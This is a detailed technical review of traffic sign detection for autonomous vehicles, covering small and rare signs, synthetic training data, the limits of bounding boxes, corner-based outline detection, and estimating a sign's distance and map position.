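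Changes to the rest of the network have brought smaller gains. The extra input block that Maruf and colleagues designed for faint signs raised the score over the original model by 6.2 points on signs from Bangladesh, 2.5 on signs from China and 2.4 on signs from Germany, all with a 640-pixel input. An unmodified YOLOv11 still scored one point higher on the Chinese signs. The motorway results used different images, so the sizes of the gains aren't strictly comparable, but a block inside the network can only use the pixels it receives.

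### What retraining leaves behind

To judge the case for retraining, it helps to vary training and resolution separately on the same signs. The experiments that Ertler and colleagues published with the Mapillary sign dataset in 2019 come closest. They are old by the standards of this field, and the detector was a Faster R-CNN, but the scores cover only signs and come in three size bands. The researchers limited the longer side of each test image to either 2,048 or 4,000 pixels. Their comparison of starting weights on TT100K, between general ImageNet photographs and worldwide signs, also covered Mapillary Vistas, an older set of 20,000 street images from around the world. The scores are AP at an IoU threshold of 0.50:

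| Test signs | Starting weights | Longest side | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapillary signs | General | 2,048 | 52.3 | 88.9 | 94.7 |
| Mapillary signs | General | 4,000 | 73.0 | 91.9 | 93.6 |
| Vistas | General | 2,048 | 30.7 | 75.3 | 86.5 |
| Vistas | Worldwide signs | 2,048 | 33.6 | 79.5 | 89.5 |
| Vistas | General | 4,000 | 46.6 | 79.9 | 85.4 |
| Vistas | Worldwide signs | 4,000 | 51.0 | 83.5 | 88.3 |
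| TT100K | General | 2,048 | 84.0 | 95.9 | 90.1 |
| TT100K | Worldwide signs | 2,048 | 93.1 | 99.0 | 98.4 |

On Vistas, better training added 2.9 points for small signs at the lower resolution, while the higher resolution added 15.9 with no change in training. Large signs gained about as much from the better training as small ones, so the gap between their scores stayed at 56 points. Doubling the depth of the network also helped far less than raising the resolution. On the Mapillary signs, it raised the small-sign score from 52.3 to 56.6 at 2,048 pixels, while the shallower network reached 73.0 at 4,000 pixels.

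Retraining helped more on TT100K. Small signs gained 9.1 points from the worldwide weights, and their gap to medium signs fell from 11.9 points to 5.9. TT100K images are 2,048 pixels square, so the software didn't have to shrink them. The dataset is also fairly small, and all its images come from one type of camera. Most likely, the detector was held back on TT100K by a shortage of examples, which retraining can fix, and on Vistas by a shortage of pixels, which retraining does little to fix.

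Recognition of small signs has also improved without sharper images. The TT100K team's model scored 68.3 on finding and correctly naming small signs, by the metric of Ertler and colleagues. A separate classifier raised this to 83.9, and pretraining both the detector and the classifier on signs from around the world raised it to 91.3.

However, an average can hide losses. The detector of Maruf and colleagues beat the best of the older YOLO models by an average of 35.9 points on the four Bangladeshi sign classes where the older models did worst, but trailed by 31.0 points on the four where they did best. Chance may explain part of this pattern, since the test set has only 662 images for 15 classes, and sorting classes by the older models' scores picks out their lucky and unlucky results. But the drop from 91.5 to 32.0 on signs for a sharp left bend is hard to attribute to chance. The researchers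 suspect it happened because they flipped training images left to right without changing the labels, which makes a left-bend sign look like a right-bend one. Yet the older models, trained with the same settings, scored between 85.8 and 91.5 on that sign, so something in the new network must also contribute.

It is harder to say whether accuracy survives a change of country. A single detector can work in many countries if its training covers them. The detector of Ertler and colleagues reached an overall AP of 87.3 on the Mapillary test images, which come from nearly every inhabited region and were taken far apart from one another. Its transfer results are also encouraging, but in each case Ertler and colleagues trained it further on the new collection before testing it.

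None of these studies trains a detector on one country's signs and tests it, unchanged, on another's. Maruf and colleagues trained a separate model for each of their three countries, explaining that the sign classes don't match. They propose to merge the classes and run such a test in future. The hidden images of the AI City Challenge included a city absent from the training data, but Agbobli and colleagues could report only one score for the familiar and unfamiliar cities together. The nearest evidence comes from the earlier multi-modal study, in which accuracy fell on a second dataset collected with identical sensors and recovered after further training.

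Cameras also differ between most sign datasets. According to Mishra and colleagues, images in the American LISA collection average 880 pixels across, German ones 1,360, Chinese ones 2,048 and the worldwide Mapillary ones 3,407. At the same viewing angle and distance, the formula for pixel width makes a sign nearly four times as wide in a Mapillary image as in a LISA one. A detector trained on one and tested on the other therefore faces a change in sign size as well as design. A fair test across countries would have to match the signs' pixel sizes first, or researchers could easily mistake a loss of resolution for a failure to recognise foreign signs.

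## Sign types and shapes that pretraining did not cover

Small signs are hard for any detector. Other signs are hard because the detector has no class for them, because it saw few examples in training, or because their outline is unusual. Unusual outlines include inverted triangles, diamonds, pentagons, long direction panels and variable message signs, whose lit text changes. These difficulties often occur together, so it is easy to blame a sign's shape when the real problem is a shortage of examples. But a missing class needs a new label, a rare class needs more examples, and a very long panel may need a detector that handles boxes differently.

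### Signs with no label

The stop sign is the only traffic sign among COCO's classes, so a COCO detector used without further training either ignores a yield sign or mislabels it. The most likely wrong label is "stop sign", since both signs are flat, red and white, and mounted on poles. Changing the confidence threshold only replaces one error with the other.

*How are Drivers' Stress Levels and Emotions Associated with the Driving Context?* (2022) tried Mask R-CNN pretrained on COCO to detect when drivers in its videos passed stop signs and speed limit signs. On this real driving video, the model often labelled any kind of traffic sign as a stop sign, so the researchers trained a YOLOv5 detector on the two sign types instead. Mistaking other signs for stop signs could make an autonomous car brake on an open road.

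COCO's short list has also shaped research on attacks. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023) notes that several early experiments attacked only the stop sign class of a general detector.

Much longer class lists also leave gaps. Ertler and colleagues drew boxes around 257,543 signs in their fully annotated images, but only 82,724, or 32%, belong to one of their 313 classes. Another 85,122 were too small, blurred or hidden to classify. The remaining 89,697 also have no class, and they outnumber the signs that do. They include 23,407 direction signs, 9,141 information signs and 21,897 signs whose design the annotators identified but left off the list.

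A detector trained on these boxes can still find a direction panel, and a separate classifier can then label it "other sign". This is safer than no detection, since the car at least has a record of a sign it could not identify.

### Asking for a sign by name

Text-prompted detectors could fill such gaps without retraining. *Unleashing the Capabilities of Large Vision-Language Models for Intelligent Perception* tested four of them on street images from Wuhan, first with prompts alone ("zero-shot") and then after fine-tuning on images from the same city. The scores are AP at an IoU threshold of 0.50, averaged over ten classes:

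| Detector | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| GLIP | 15.4 | 47.9 |
| YOLO-World | 22.9 | 69.1 |
| OV-DINO | 26.2 | 78.8 |
| MM-Grounding DINO | 28.9 | 83.1 |

Only one of the ten classes is "traffic sign". The others include bollards, manhole covers and trash bins, so these averages are weak evidence about signs. The paper reports results by class for MM-Grounding DINO, fine-tuned with a method that keeps the text prompts. Fine-tuning raised its score on signs from 38.9 to 77.7. That score was above the ten-class average before fine-tuning and below it afterward, while the score on bollards rose from 1.8 to 90.7. The detector could evidently recognize some traffic signs before fine-tuning, but not reliably.

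Fine-tuning can also leave a detector unable to find objects it could detect before. Conventional fine-tuning on the ten roadside classes cut MM-Grounding DINO's score on COCO's classes from 50.4 to 0.1. The version that kept its text prompts still scored 47.4 on COCO and did slightly better on roadside objects. This loss matters for a car that uses one detector for signs, pedestrians and vehicles.

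Detecting a traffic sign is also much easier than identifying which sign it is. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested only identification, using cropped images of signs in 454 classes. Their dataset, TS-1M, merges many national collections and contains about 1.27 million images. With only the class names as prompts, the vision-language models CLIP, LLaVA and BLIP identified 6.6%, 10.6% and 14.3% of the signs correctly. Adding descriptions of where each sign stands and what rule it imposes raised these figures to 9.7%, 17.2% and 17.5%. After training on the dataset, all three models scored above 94%.

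Prompt wording matters even after fine-tuning. A CLIP model fine-tuned on class names alone scored 95.5% when prompted with only class names, but 67.4% when Zhao and colleagues added the descriptions at test time. Anyone who deploys a prompted system should therefore test it with the exact wording it will use.

Newer, larger models do better than CLIP, BLIP and LLaVA. In *SignReasoner* (2026), the best model without further training, InternVL3-78B, reached 68.0% in a captioning test on complex signs, but only 56% on direction signs. A fixed list of classes suits direction signs poorly because each one can combine different place names, arrows and road numbers.

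*SignRAG* (Zhu and Sidhu, 2025) avoids retraining in another way. A vision-language model describes the sign in words, software uses the description to look up similar designs in a database, and a language model chooses among them. Adding a sign type then means adding a reference design to the database. However, the system still needs a detector to find the sign first when it works on whole road scenes.

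### Signs with few examples

A class can be on a detector's list and still be too rare for the detector to learn well. Zhao and colleagues scored classes with fewer than 40 test images separately. At the dataset's overall ratio of training to test images, such a class would have fewer than about 180 training images, some of them altered copies of others. ResNet50, a standard image classifier, classified 92.6% of all signs correctly but only 83.8% of the rare ones. CLIP, after fine-tuning, fell only from 95.3% to 92.9%. One possible reason is that class names connect a rare sign to common ones, such as "speed limit 35" to other speed limits. But text can't be the whole explanation, because LLaVA also uses it and fell 7.5 points.

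The same researchers tested whether a model can name familiar sign types in an unfamiliar national design. For each of nine countries, they removed all images from that country's region, trained on the rest, and tested on the country's signs. In a tenth test, they held out the worldwide Mapillary collection. Across the ten tests, ResNet50 averaged 89.0% and CLIP 93.5%. A foreign design seems to lower ResNet50's score less than rarity does, though the comparison is rough because the test images differ.

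These models were given cropped signs, so the test does not show whether a detector would find foreign signs in a full scene. The roadside study suggests that new surroundings alone can lower a detector's score. On images from Shanghai, its detector scored 53.2 when trained there and 40.6 when trained in Wuhan. Both cities follow the same national sign standard, although the scores again cover all ten object classes.

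Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested the detection of rare signs directly in *Structured-Prior-Guided Diffusion Inpainting with Physical Consistency for Traffic Sign Augmentation*. The version of the Chinese TT100K dataset they used has 184 sign categories, and 83 of them have fewer than ten examples. They trained a small YOLO26 detector with an extra-fine grid on 14 common classes, 19 rare classes and a catch-all class. At an IoU threshold of 0.50, it scored 96.6 on the common classes and 67.2 on the rare ones. When they used only a tenth of the training images, the score on rare signs fell to 1.5.

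### Manufacturing the missing examples

Collecting more road images adds few examples of rare signs, so the usual alternative is to generate synthetic ones. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025) describes the common method, which is to take a drawing of the sign, tilt and scale it, vary its colours, place it on a background and perhaps blur the result. *Deep Traffic Sign Detection and Recognition Without Target Domain Real Images* (2020) is an extreme case, in which a detector was trained on sign drawings pasted onto COCO photographs. The researchers first removed photographs labelled with vehicles, traffic lights or stop signs, so that the backgrounds would not be traffic scenes.

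Li and colleagues replace pasting with a diffusion model, an image generator that here repaints a selected part of a photograph. Their software selects an existing sign in a road scene and gives the model three descriptions of the new one:

- a structured label, such as "maximum speed limit" with the value 100;
- a front-view drawing of the official design, recoloured with colours measured in the photograph;
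- the same drawing warped to the position and angle of the old sign.

The model then renders the new sign into the scene with matching lighting and blur. The researchers compared this method with two simpler ones that paste signs in, one with hard edges and the other with blended edges. "Pooled" AP treats the 19 rare classes as one, so confusing one rare sign with another does not lower the score. The last column averages the classes' separate scores.

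| Training images | Rare signs, pooled AP | Rare signs, mean AP by class |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 67.2 | 48.3 |
| Real plus pasted signs, hard edges | 80.8 | 70.2 |
| Real plus pasted signs, blended edges | 79.2 | 65.5 |
| Real plus repainted signs | 82.9 | 82.5 |

Synthetic signs clearly help, but most of the pooled gain comes from simple pasting. The test set contains only 84 rare signs, so the 2.1-point lead of repainting over pasting amounts to about two signs. Repainting has a larger lead in the class average, but some classes have a single test sign, and detecting or missing it can move the class's score from one end of the scale to the other. Each figure also comes from one training run. With a tenth of the real images, repainting scored 10.7 and hard-edged pasting 11.1, so neither made up for such a severe shortage.

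A detector can also learn errors from synthetic data, for example if the generator paints "10" on a sign labeled "100". In a separate test on speed limits, text-recognition software read the intended value on 91.1% of the generator's repainted signs and 44.2% of those repainted by FLUX.1 Fill, a general model several times larger. Li and colleagues discard a synthetic sign if the software reads a different valid limit, but they have no automatic check for the symbols on warning signs.

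The generator produces 22 types of circular speed limit sign and 19 types of triangular warning sign, and was trained on 1.67 million of a mapping company's sign images. It can't yet produce diamond-shaped signs, pentagonal signs or long panels. Pasting signs into images isn't limited to certain shapes, because it needs only a drawing of each sign.

### How much a detector relies on the outline

In *Effects of Real-Life Traffic Sign Alteration on YOLOv7* (2023), Riya, Hoque and colleagues changed signs in visible, non-adversarial ways to find out which features a detector uses. They fine-tuned a pretrained YOLOv7 to detect stop signs, speed limits, pedestrian crossings and traffic lights. It scored 97.5 on unaltered images at an IoU threshold of 0.50, though only nine of the 136 test objects were stop signs.

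The detector still reported a stop sign with more than 80% confidence when the octagon was green. It did the same for two red octagons that carried the letters "KFC" instead of "STOP". An octagon with either the red colour or the word "STOP" was therefore enough for this detector.

Artificial snow gave a similar result. Detection stopped when snow covered the upper part of the octagon, but not when the same amount covered the lower part. The outline didn't have to look regular, though, as the detector began to fail only when the sign was turned more than 70 degrees from the camera, where an octagon looks about a third as wide as it is high.

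An earlier test of a commercial product supports the same conclusion. *MobilBye* (2019) projected speed limit signs in the wrong colours in front of a Mobileye 630 PRO driver-assistance camera, which accepted all of them, including a black-and-white one. The paper concludes that the camera relies only on shape. This is too strong if "shape" means the sign's outline, because the camera must also distinguish the digits to report a speed limit.

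The YOLOv7 result is probably due largely to the short class list. The stop sign was the only octagon among the four classes, so the network could separate it from the others without reading the word. The COCO model in the driver-stress study made the opposite mistake and accepted signs of other shapes as stop signs. Both errors make sense if a detector learns only the differences that its training labels require. A detector that must separate dozens of circular speed limit signs needs more than their outline. Riya and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether similar-looking signs confuse the model.

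### Whether an unusual shape is itself a handicap

For detectors that use anchors, or preset boxes, one handicap for long panels follows directly from geometry. Suppose a preset box and a panel have the same centre and the same area, which is the best case for presets less elongated than the panel. If *a* is the preset's width divided by its height and *r* is the same ratio for the panel, their overlap is

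IoU = q/(2 − q), where q = √(a/r)

Faster R-CNN's usual anchor boxes are at most twice as wide as they are high. At best, such a box has an IoU of 0.69 with a panel three times as wide as it is high, 0.55 with one four times as wide, and 0.41 with one six times as wide. If training requires an IoU of at least 0.5, no anchor matches a panel more than 4.5 times as wide as it is high. Many detectors then use the closest anchor, so the panel still contributes to training, but less than a squarer sign would. The network must also learn to stretch the anchor much further to fit the panel.

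Engineers can fix this problem by adding longer preset boxes or choosing presets to fit the training signs. Anchor-free detectors don't have the problem. Most other unusual signs don't cause it, because octagons and diamonds fit in a square box, and even an equilateral triangle's box has an IoU of 0.87 with a square preset.

For signs other than long panels, the evidence that shape itself lowers detection is weak. Few studies besides Lee and Kim's score detection by outline, but the results by sign type from Maruf and colleagues allow a partial check. These are AP scores at an IoU threshold of 0.50 for three standard detectors:

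| Signs | Usual outline | YOLOv8 | YOLOv10 | YOLOv11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, warning | Triangle | 84.7 | 85.5 | 86.4 |
| China, prohibitory | Circle | 79.8 | 79.4 | 81.0 |
| China, mandatory | Circle | 73.7 | 72.8 | 73.9 |
| Germany, danger | Triangle | 94.9 | 90.6 | 87.8 |
| Germany, prohibitory | Circle | 79.9 | 91.9 | 90.7 |
| Germany, mandatory | Circle | 71.1 | 72.6 | 73.3 |
| Germany, others | Mixed | 63.6 | 75.5 | 82.5 |

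Mandatory and prohibitory signs are both usually circular, yet their scores differ by 6 to 19 points. The German "others" group includes the octagonal stop sign, the inverted-triangle yield sign and the diamond-shaped priority sign. Two of the three detectors did better on this group than on circular mandatory signs. In Bangladesh, where warning signs share a triangular outline, YOLOv8 scored 88.7 on signs for road humps and 18.0 on signs for side roads to the right. Something other than the outline must cause differences this large. Possible causes include the number of examples, the size of the signs, and how closely their symbols resemble one another.

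The Chinese experiment with rare signs comes closest to separating shape from rarity. Its common and rare classes are all circles or triangles, yet the detector scored 29 points lower on the rare ones. Adding synthetic examples recovered about half of that gap without changing the signs' shapes or the detector's design. A shortage of examples can therefore greatly lower a detector's score on signs with ordinary outlines. An equally controlled test for diamonds or pentagons would train a detector on matched numbers and sizes of each outline. Pasting signs into images would make this fairly easy.

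## What a rectangular box gets wrong about a sign

An unusual outline may not make a sign much harder to detect, but it affects how well the detector's output describes the sign. Most signs don't fill an upright rectangle, so even a perfect bounding box contains some background, however well the detector is trained. The network also places the sides of the box slightly wrong. This regression error matters most for small signs, and better training reduces it.

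### The background in a perfect box

A circular sign of width *w* fills 79% of its box, because the circle has an area of πw²/4 and the box has an area of w². A stop sign, which is a square without its four corners, fills 83%. A triangle or a diamond fills exactly half. Only an upright rectangular sign fills its box completely.

Rotation makes the fit worse for some shapes. The camera may roll as the car leans, or the pole may lean. If a rectangular sign of width *w* and height *h* appears rotated by an angle θ, its box is w cos θ + h sin θ wide and w sin θ + h cos θ high. The box grows, although the sign itself covers as many pixels as before. This is how much of the box each shape fills:

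| Shape | Upright | Rotated 2° | Rotated 5° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel four times as wide as high | 100% | 87% | 73% |
| Square | 100% | 93% | 85% |
| Octagon | 83% | 81% | 78% |
| Circle | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| Triangle | 50% | 49% | 48% |
| Diamond | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Long panels lose the most, and circles lose nothing.

A slanted view also enlarges the box if the sign is above the camera, as most signs are. The top and bottom edges then slope in the image, with the nearer end of each higher than the farther end. Suppose a sign 0.75 metres square is 10 metres ahead, with its lower edge 2 metres above the camera, and is turned 30 degrees away from the camera. For the 60-degree example camera, the sign's two upright edges are 85 and 82 pixels high, but the box is 93 pixels high because it runs from the bottom of the far edge to the top of the near one.

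Detection scores don't reflect this background because the annotated boxes are upright rectangles too. For the Vistas images, Ertler and colleagues converted pixel-accurate sign outlines into boxes by taking the smallest and largest coordinates on each axis. A detector that reproduces such a box exactly gets an IoU of 1, even if the sign is a diamond. Measured against the diamond's outline, the same box would have an IoU of 0.50 and fail the usual test, which requires more than 0.5.

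### Misplaced boxes on small signs

Suppose a square box has the right width *w* but lies *d* pixels too far to the right and *d* pixels too low. Its IoU with the correct box is

IoU = (w − d)² / (2w² − (w − d)²)

Only the ratio of *d* to *w* matters, so the same error in pixels costs a small sign far more than a large one:

| Box width | IoU with a 2-pixel error on both axes | Largest such error at an IoU of 0.50 | Largest such error at an IoU of 0.75 |
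|---|---|---|---|
| 12 px | 0.53 | 2.2 px | 0.9 px |
| 24 px | 0.72 | 4.4 px | 1.8 px |
| 48 px | 0.85 | 8.8 px | 3.6 px |
| 96 px | 0.92 | 17.6 px | 7.1 px |

Even a good detector can have a two-pixel error on a 12-pixel sign. If the annotator drew the box one pixel too far left and the detector places it one pixel too far right, the boxes differ by two pixels.

*A Normalized Gaussian Wasserstein Distance for Tiny Object Detection* (2021) gives a more extreme comparison, in which a diagonal shift of four pixels leaves an IoU of 0.65 for a 36-pixel box and 0.06 for a 6-pixel box. The paper adds that when a detector is trained by matching preset boxes to objects by IoU, a slight shift can change a box's label from tiny object to background. The network then learns from contradictory examples, which can make it miss small objects as well as misplace them.

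On clear images, regression error can be very small. Lee and Kim trained an ordinary box version of their detector on the German benchmark GTSDB, and its boxes overlapped the annotated ones by 91% to 92% on average. If the boxes were the right size, that overlap would correspond to a diagonal shift of about 2% of the sign's width. For a triangular sign in such an image, the background included in the box is a far larger error than the shift.

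IoU also doesn't distinguish a displaced box from an oversized one, even though they suit different uses. A 12-pixel sign has an IoU of 0.53 with a box that lies two pixels off on both axes, and also with a centred box 16.5 pixels wide. The displaced box cuts off a sixth of the sign on each of two sides, which may remove part of a digit, but its height is right, so software can still use it to estimate the sign's distance. The oversized box contains the whole sign, but a distance estimate based on its height is 27% too short.

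### Predicting the outline instead

The most direct remedy is the outline detector of Lee and Kim. Step by step, it works as follows:

1. Like other anchor-based detectors, it starts from preset boxes at every grid point.
2. An ordinary detector predicts how far to move two opposite corners of a preset box, which takes four numbers. This one predicts how far to move each of the four corners, which takes eight, so the result can be any four-sided figure.
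3. The four points it aims for are "template vertices", the corners of the tightest four-sided frame around the sign. For a stop sign, they lie just outside the sign, where the corners of the uncut square would be.
4. A separate output classifies the shape as a rectangle, diamond, octagon or background.
5. Software computes the perspective transformation that carries the corners of a standard drawing of that shape to the four predicted points. The transformation has eight unknowns, and each point supplies two equations, so four points determine it.
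6. Software applies the transformation to the outline in the drawing, such as the eight corners of an octagon, and obtains the outline in the image.

This scheme works for circular signs if the four points are the ends of the long and short axes of the circle's ellipse in the image. It works less well for triangular signs, because three corners determine only an affine transformation, which ignores perspective. *REAP* (2022), a benchmark that renders adversarial patches onto photographed signs, has the same limitation with triangles.

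The researchers trained the detector on 33,360 of their San Diego images and tested it on 3,719 from different routes. They left out training images with partly hidden signs because hidden corners can't be marked accurately. Close-up signs were strongly distorted but scarce, so the researchers made ten warped copies of each of about 620 images that contained a large sign. They also added 5,000 images without signs in which an earlier version of the detector had mistakenly found one.

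Vertex error is the average distance between the predicted and the annotated corners of the outline, in pixels of a 1,280-by-720 image. It covers only the signs that the detector found:

| Shape | Signs in training set | Signs tested | Precision | Recall | Vertex error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | 45,961 | 6,444 | 0.895 | 0.705 | 2.59 px |
| Diamond | 10,772 | 1,124 | 0.887 | 0.877 | 2.09 px |
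| Octagon | 959 | 47 | 0.913 | 0.894 | 2.28 px |

The detector missed 30% of rectangular signs, even though they had 48 times as many training examples as octagons and their shape is closest to that of the preset boxes. Lee and Kim suggest that this is because rectangular signs vary more in appearance and resemble many other objects, such as advertisements. Precision was about the same for all three shapes, so the detector was no more prone to false alarms on rectangles. Lookalikes could still have lowered recall, because a network trained against them learns to give doubtful rectangles low scores.

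The octagon figures are much less certain. A recall of 0.894 on 47 signs means the detector found 42 and missed 5, and with so few signs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 95%. The paper's description of the test set also lists only 43 octagons, not 47.

An average vertex error of 2.5 pixels also falls short of the pixel-level accuracy the researchers consider necessary for mapping. An extra step that shifts the outline onto the strongest nearby edges reduced the error from 2.68 to 2.26 pixels and took 1.2 milliseconds. Low resolution reduces corner accuracy more than detection accuracy. When the researchers halved the width and height of the input to a faster version, mAP fell from 86.5 to 82.8, while vertex error rose by nearly a fifth, from 3.13 to 3.72 pixels.

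Labelling corners takes work, but detection barely improved beyond 10,000 training images. At an IoU threshold of 0.50, the detector's mAP rose from 0.54 with 5,000 images to 0.89 with 10,000. Vertex error continued to fall slightly as more images were added.

The obvious alternative to predicting corners is segmentation. To compare the two, the researchers cropped a patch around each detected sign, segmented it with a second network and fitted a polygon to the result. This gave a vertex error of 3.29 pixels, against 2.70 for predicted corners. It also took 189 milliseconds per image, not counting the polygon fitting, against 126. However, the segmentation network was adapted from a 2015 design, so a current one might well close the 0.6-pixel gap.

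### The rotation test

Lee and Kim also ran 100 simulations to test how boxes affect the accuracy of a map. A virtual camera photographed a sign three metres wide and two metres high, then moved five metres forward, rolled by between 0 and 2 degrees, and photographed it again. They added random noise to the corners and triangulated the sign's position from the two images, once using the true corners and once using the corners of the upright box. Without roll, both methods were equally accurate. As the roll increased, the error from boxes grew, while the error from true corners stayed small and steady.

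Such a small rotation matters because a car can estimate its distance from a sign by how fast the sign grows in the camera image as the car moves forward. If the sign looks 20% larger after the car has driven five metres, it is now 25 metres away (5/0.2). But a 2-degree roll between the two images makes the box around a sign three metres wide and two metres high 5% taller, so the sign seems to have grown by 26% and the estimate drops to 19 metres.

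The researchers triangulated the corners of the box and then took the middle of the result. They don't report what happens if software triangulates the centre of the box directly. That might remove much of the error, because when a rectangular sign rotates in the image, its box grows but stays centred on the sign.

It is also unclear how often a camera rolls by 2 degrees within five metres. *An End-to-End System for Crowdsourced 3d Maps for Autonomous Vehicles* (Dabeer, Gowaikar and colleagues, 2017) reports that the camera's angle to the road changes by a few degrees with passengers and load. Most of that change happens between journeys, but the simulation varied the angle between two frames of the same journey.

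### Corners and masks in real systems

Dabeer and colleagues, who work at Qualcomm like the designers of the corner detector, used its corners to build a real map. Their car had one front camera and consumer-grade GPS. Software triangulated each sign's corners during a drive, and a server merged the results of many drives. After 25 drives, the corners were on average 17 centimetres from where a professional survey of 31 signs in San Diego had placed them. This shows that predicted corners are good enough for a precise map, but not that boxes would be worse, because the researchers didn't build the same map from boxes and merging 25 drives removes a lot of error by itself.

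Software can also find the outline after an ordinary detector has found the sign. Han, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Auto-calibration Method Using Stop Signs for Urban Autonomous Driving Applications*, used a Mask R-CNN pretrained on COCO to put boxes around stop signs. Inside each box, their software isolates the red octagon by colour, traces its edge to a fraction of a pixel, fits eight straight lines and takes their intersections as the corners. It discards any sign that doesn't yield exactly eight.

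The method is precise but discards many candidates. It kept 444 of 1,507 (29%) from one camera and 844 of 1,330 (63%) from another. That is acceptable for recalculating a camera's focal length as the car drives, which is the method's purpose. With one camera, the result was within about 5% of the value from a standard chessboard calibration. A car that has to obey the next stop sign can't discard most of its detections, but it could keep the box when the outline fails.

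The best recent figures for corners come from vehicles. *Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane* (Gawroński and Czajewski, 2026) detects vehicles in roadside camera images with YOLO26 and passes each crop to a second network, which predicts the four corners of the area that the vehicle covers on the road. For vehicles 40 to 80 metres away, this reduced the median position error from 5.52 metres to 0.90 metres. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of corners because the baseline treated the centre of the box as a point on the road, and on a tall vehicle that centre is well above the road. Signs are flat, so they should gain less. None of these studies compares corners with boxes on the same signs using a current detector.

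### Naming a sign from a poor crop

When a separate classifier identifies the sign, it receives only the crop. Background in the corners of the crop seems to do little harm, because the classifier's training crops contain it too. Ertler and colleagues used ordinary rectangular crops from their detector, and the combined system still reached an mAP of 83.4 over 313 sign classes. *Cross-domain Multi-step Thinking* (2024) instead segments the image, traces the sign's contour and removes everything else before a multimodal model identifies the sign. Removing the background may help a model that was not trained on sign crops, especially if a second sign is visible in the corner.

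A crop that cuts off part of the sign is more harmful, because no classifier can recover a missing digit. The red ring of a speed limit sign leaves a small margin around the digits. If the box shifts by two pixels on a sign 48 pixels wide, the crop loses only a strip of the ring. On a sign 12 pixels wide, the same shift removes a sixth of the width, which can reach the first digit.

*Beyond Benchmarks* provides some evidence that a system can classify signs correctly even when its boxes are loose. Its system, Edge-TSR, drew looser boxes than YOLO-TS, a detector designed for signs. In dense night traffic, Edge-TSR's mAP, averaged over the strict and lenient IoU thresholds, was 45.8, compared with 48.3 for YOLO-TS. Yet Edge-TSR classified 75.3% of all signs correctly, and YOLO-TS 72.9%. Edge-TSR adds a border of 20% of the box on each side, which probably helps. But it also combines its labels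 over several frames, and without that step its accuracy was only 64.8%. The comparison therefore shows that a system can make up for loose boxes, but they may still reduce its accuracy.

On unlit rural roads, the same system drew much looser boxes. Its score over all IoU thresholds was 47% of its score at 0.50, compared with 63% in dense traffic. Signs were smaller in the rural video, but they were nearly as small in a video of unfamiliar sign designs, where the ratio was 61%, so darkness probably loosened the boxes more than sign size did. The average precision of the labels on the dark roads was still 68%, compared with 75% in dense traffic, and the researchers conclude that missed signs were the main problem there.

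### Estimating distance from the size of the box

Software that knows a sign's real height *H* can turn the earlier formula for a sign's size in pixels around and calculate the distance from the height *h* of the box, with *f* again the focal length:

Z = fH/h

An error of Δh pixels in the box's height changes the estimated distance by roughly Z²Δh/(fH), so the same pixel error produces four times the error in metres when the distance doubles. With the example camera, a sign 0.75 metres high is 96 pixels high at 8.7 metres, and a two-pixel error changes the estimate by about 0.2 metres. At 69 metres the sign is only 12 pixels high. A box two pixels too tall then gives an estimate of 59 metres, and a box two pixels too short gives 83 metres.

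The background inside a perfectly fitted box also causes errors in distance estimates. The slanted sign from the earlier example is 10 metres away, but its 93-pixel box gives an estimate of 8.9 metres. A panel four times as wide as it is high is more sensitive to roll. A 2-degree roll makes its box 14% taller and the estimate 12% too short. The box's width grows by less than 1%, so width is the better measure for long panels. For a sign turned away from the camera, height is usually better, because the sign's apparent width shrinks as it turns.

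This method is also sensitive to angle when used on other objects. *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography* (2026) found that estimates from the width of a number plate were off by up to 9.8% when the camera was 3 degrees out of line. Estimates from character height, corrected for the angle, stayed within 2%. *MonoDGP* (2024), a 3D object detector, keeps the formula but trains a network to predict its error, because the height of a box also depends on the object's shape.

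A sign's real size may also be uncertain. *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2026) reports that surveys consistently rate a known physical size as the cleanest source of scale. Regulations fix the dimensions of signs, but the same design can come in several sizes. If software mistakes a 0.90-metre-high sign for the 0.75-metre version, it underestimates the distance by 17% at any range, even with a perfect box.

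*Object Tracking and Geo-localization from Street Images* (Wilson, Alshaabi and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a particular difficulty with American signs, so its detector doesn't use the formula. Besides the box and the label, the detector outputs the sign's distance in metres ahead of the camera and to the side, which it learned to predict from signs with known GPS positions. *Anchor Distance for 3D Multi-Object Distance Estimation from 2D Single Shot* (2021) also uses a network to predict distance directly, because a small error in box size can cause a large error in distance.

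### Placing the sign on a map

To put a sign on a map from a single image, software needs a direction and a distance. *Object Recognition from very few Training Examples for Enhancing Bicycle Maps* (2017) takes both from the box, using its horizontal position for the direction and its width for the distance. The direction is far more reliable. For a sign 69 metres from the paper's example camera, a two-pixel error in the box's position moves the sign 13 centimetres sideways on the map, while the same error in the box's width moves it 10 to 14 metres towards or away from the camera.

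Depth networks don't rely on the size of the box, since they estimate the distance of every pixel. *MapAnything* (Carnot, Kunze and colleagues, 2025) takes the depth either at the centre of the box or as a weighted average over the sign's segmented pixels. Using the centre tolerates some error in the box, because a box that is off by a quarter of the sign's width usually still has its centre on the sign. Averaging over the whole box would be a mistake for a triangular or diamond-shaped sign, since half of the pixels belong to the background.

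A segmented outline can cause the same trouble if it is too loose. Zhanabatyrova, Souza Leite and Xiao (2021), in *Automatic Map Update Using Dashcam Videos*, warn that if the outline spills onto a building, the sign may be placed at the building's position on the map. They keep only the pixels inside both the detector's box and the segmented area. *Exploiting Sparse Semantic HD Maps for Self-Driving Vehicle Localization* (2019) also uses segmentation to find signs, but uses a laser scanner to measure their distance.

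The depth networks cause more error than the choice of pixel. Carnot and colleagues compared four networks, in several versions, against laser scans of 20 street scenes. The version with the lowest overall error was off by an average of 3.5 metres for points 10 to 20 metres away and by 11.4 metres for points beyond 20 metres. Any error in depth produces a proportional error on the map.

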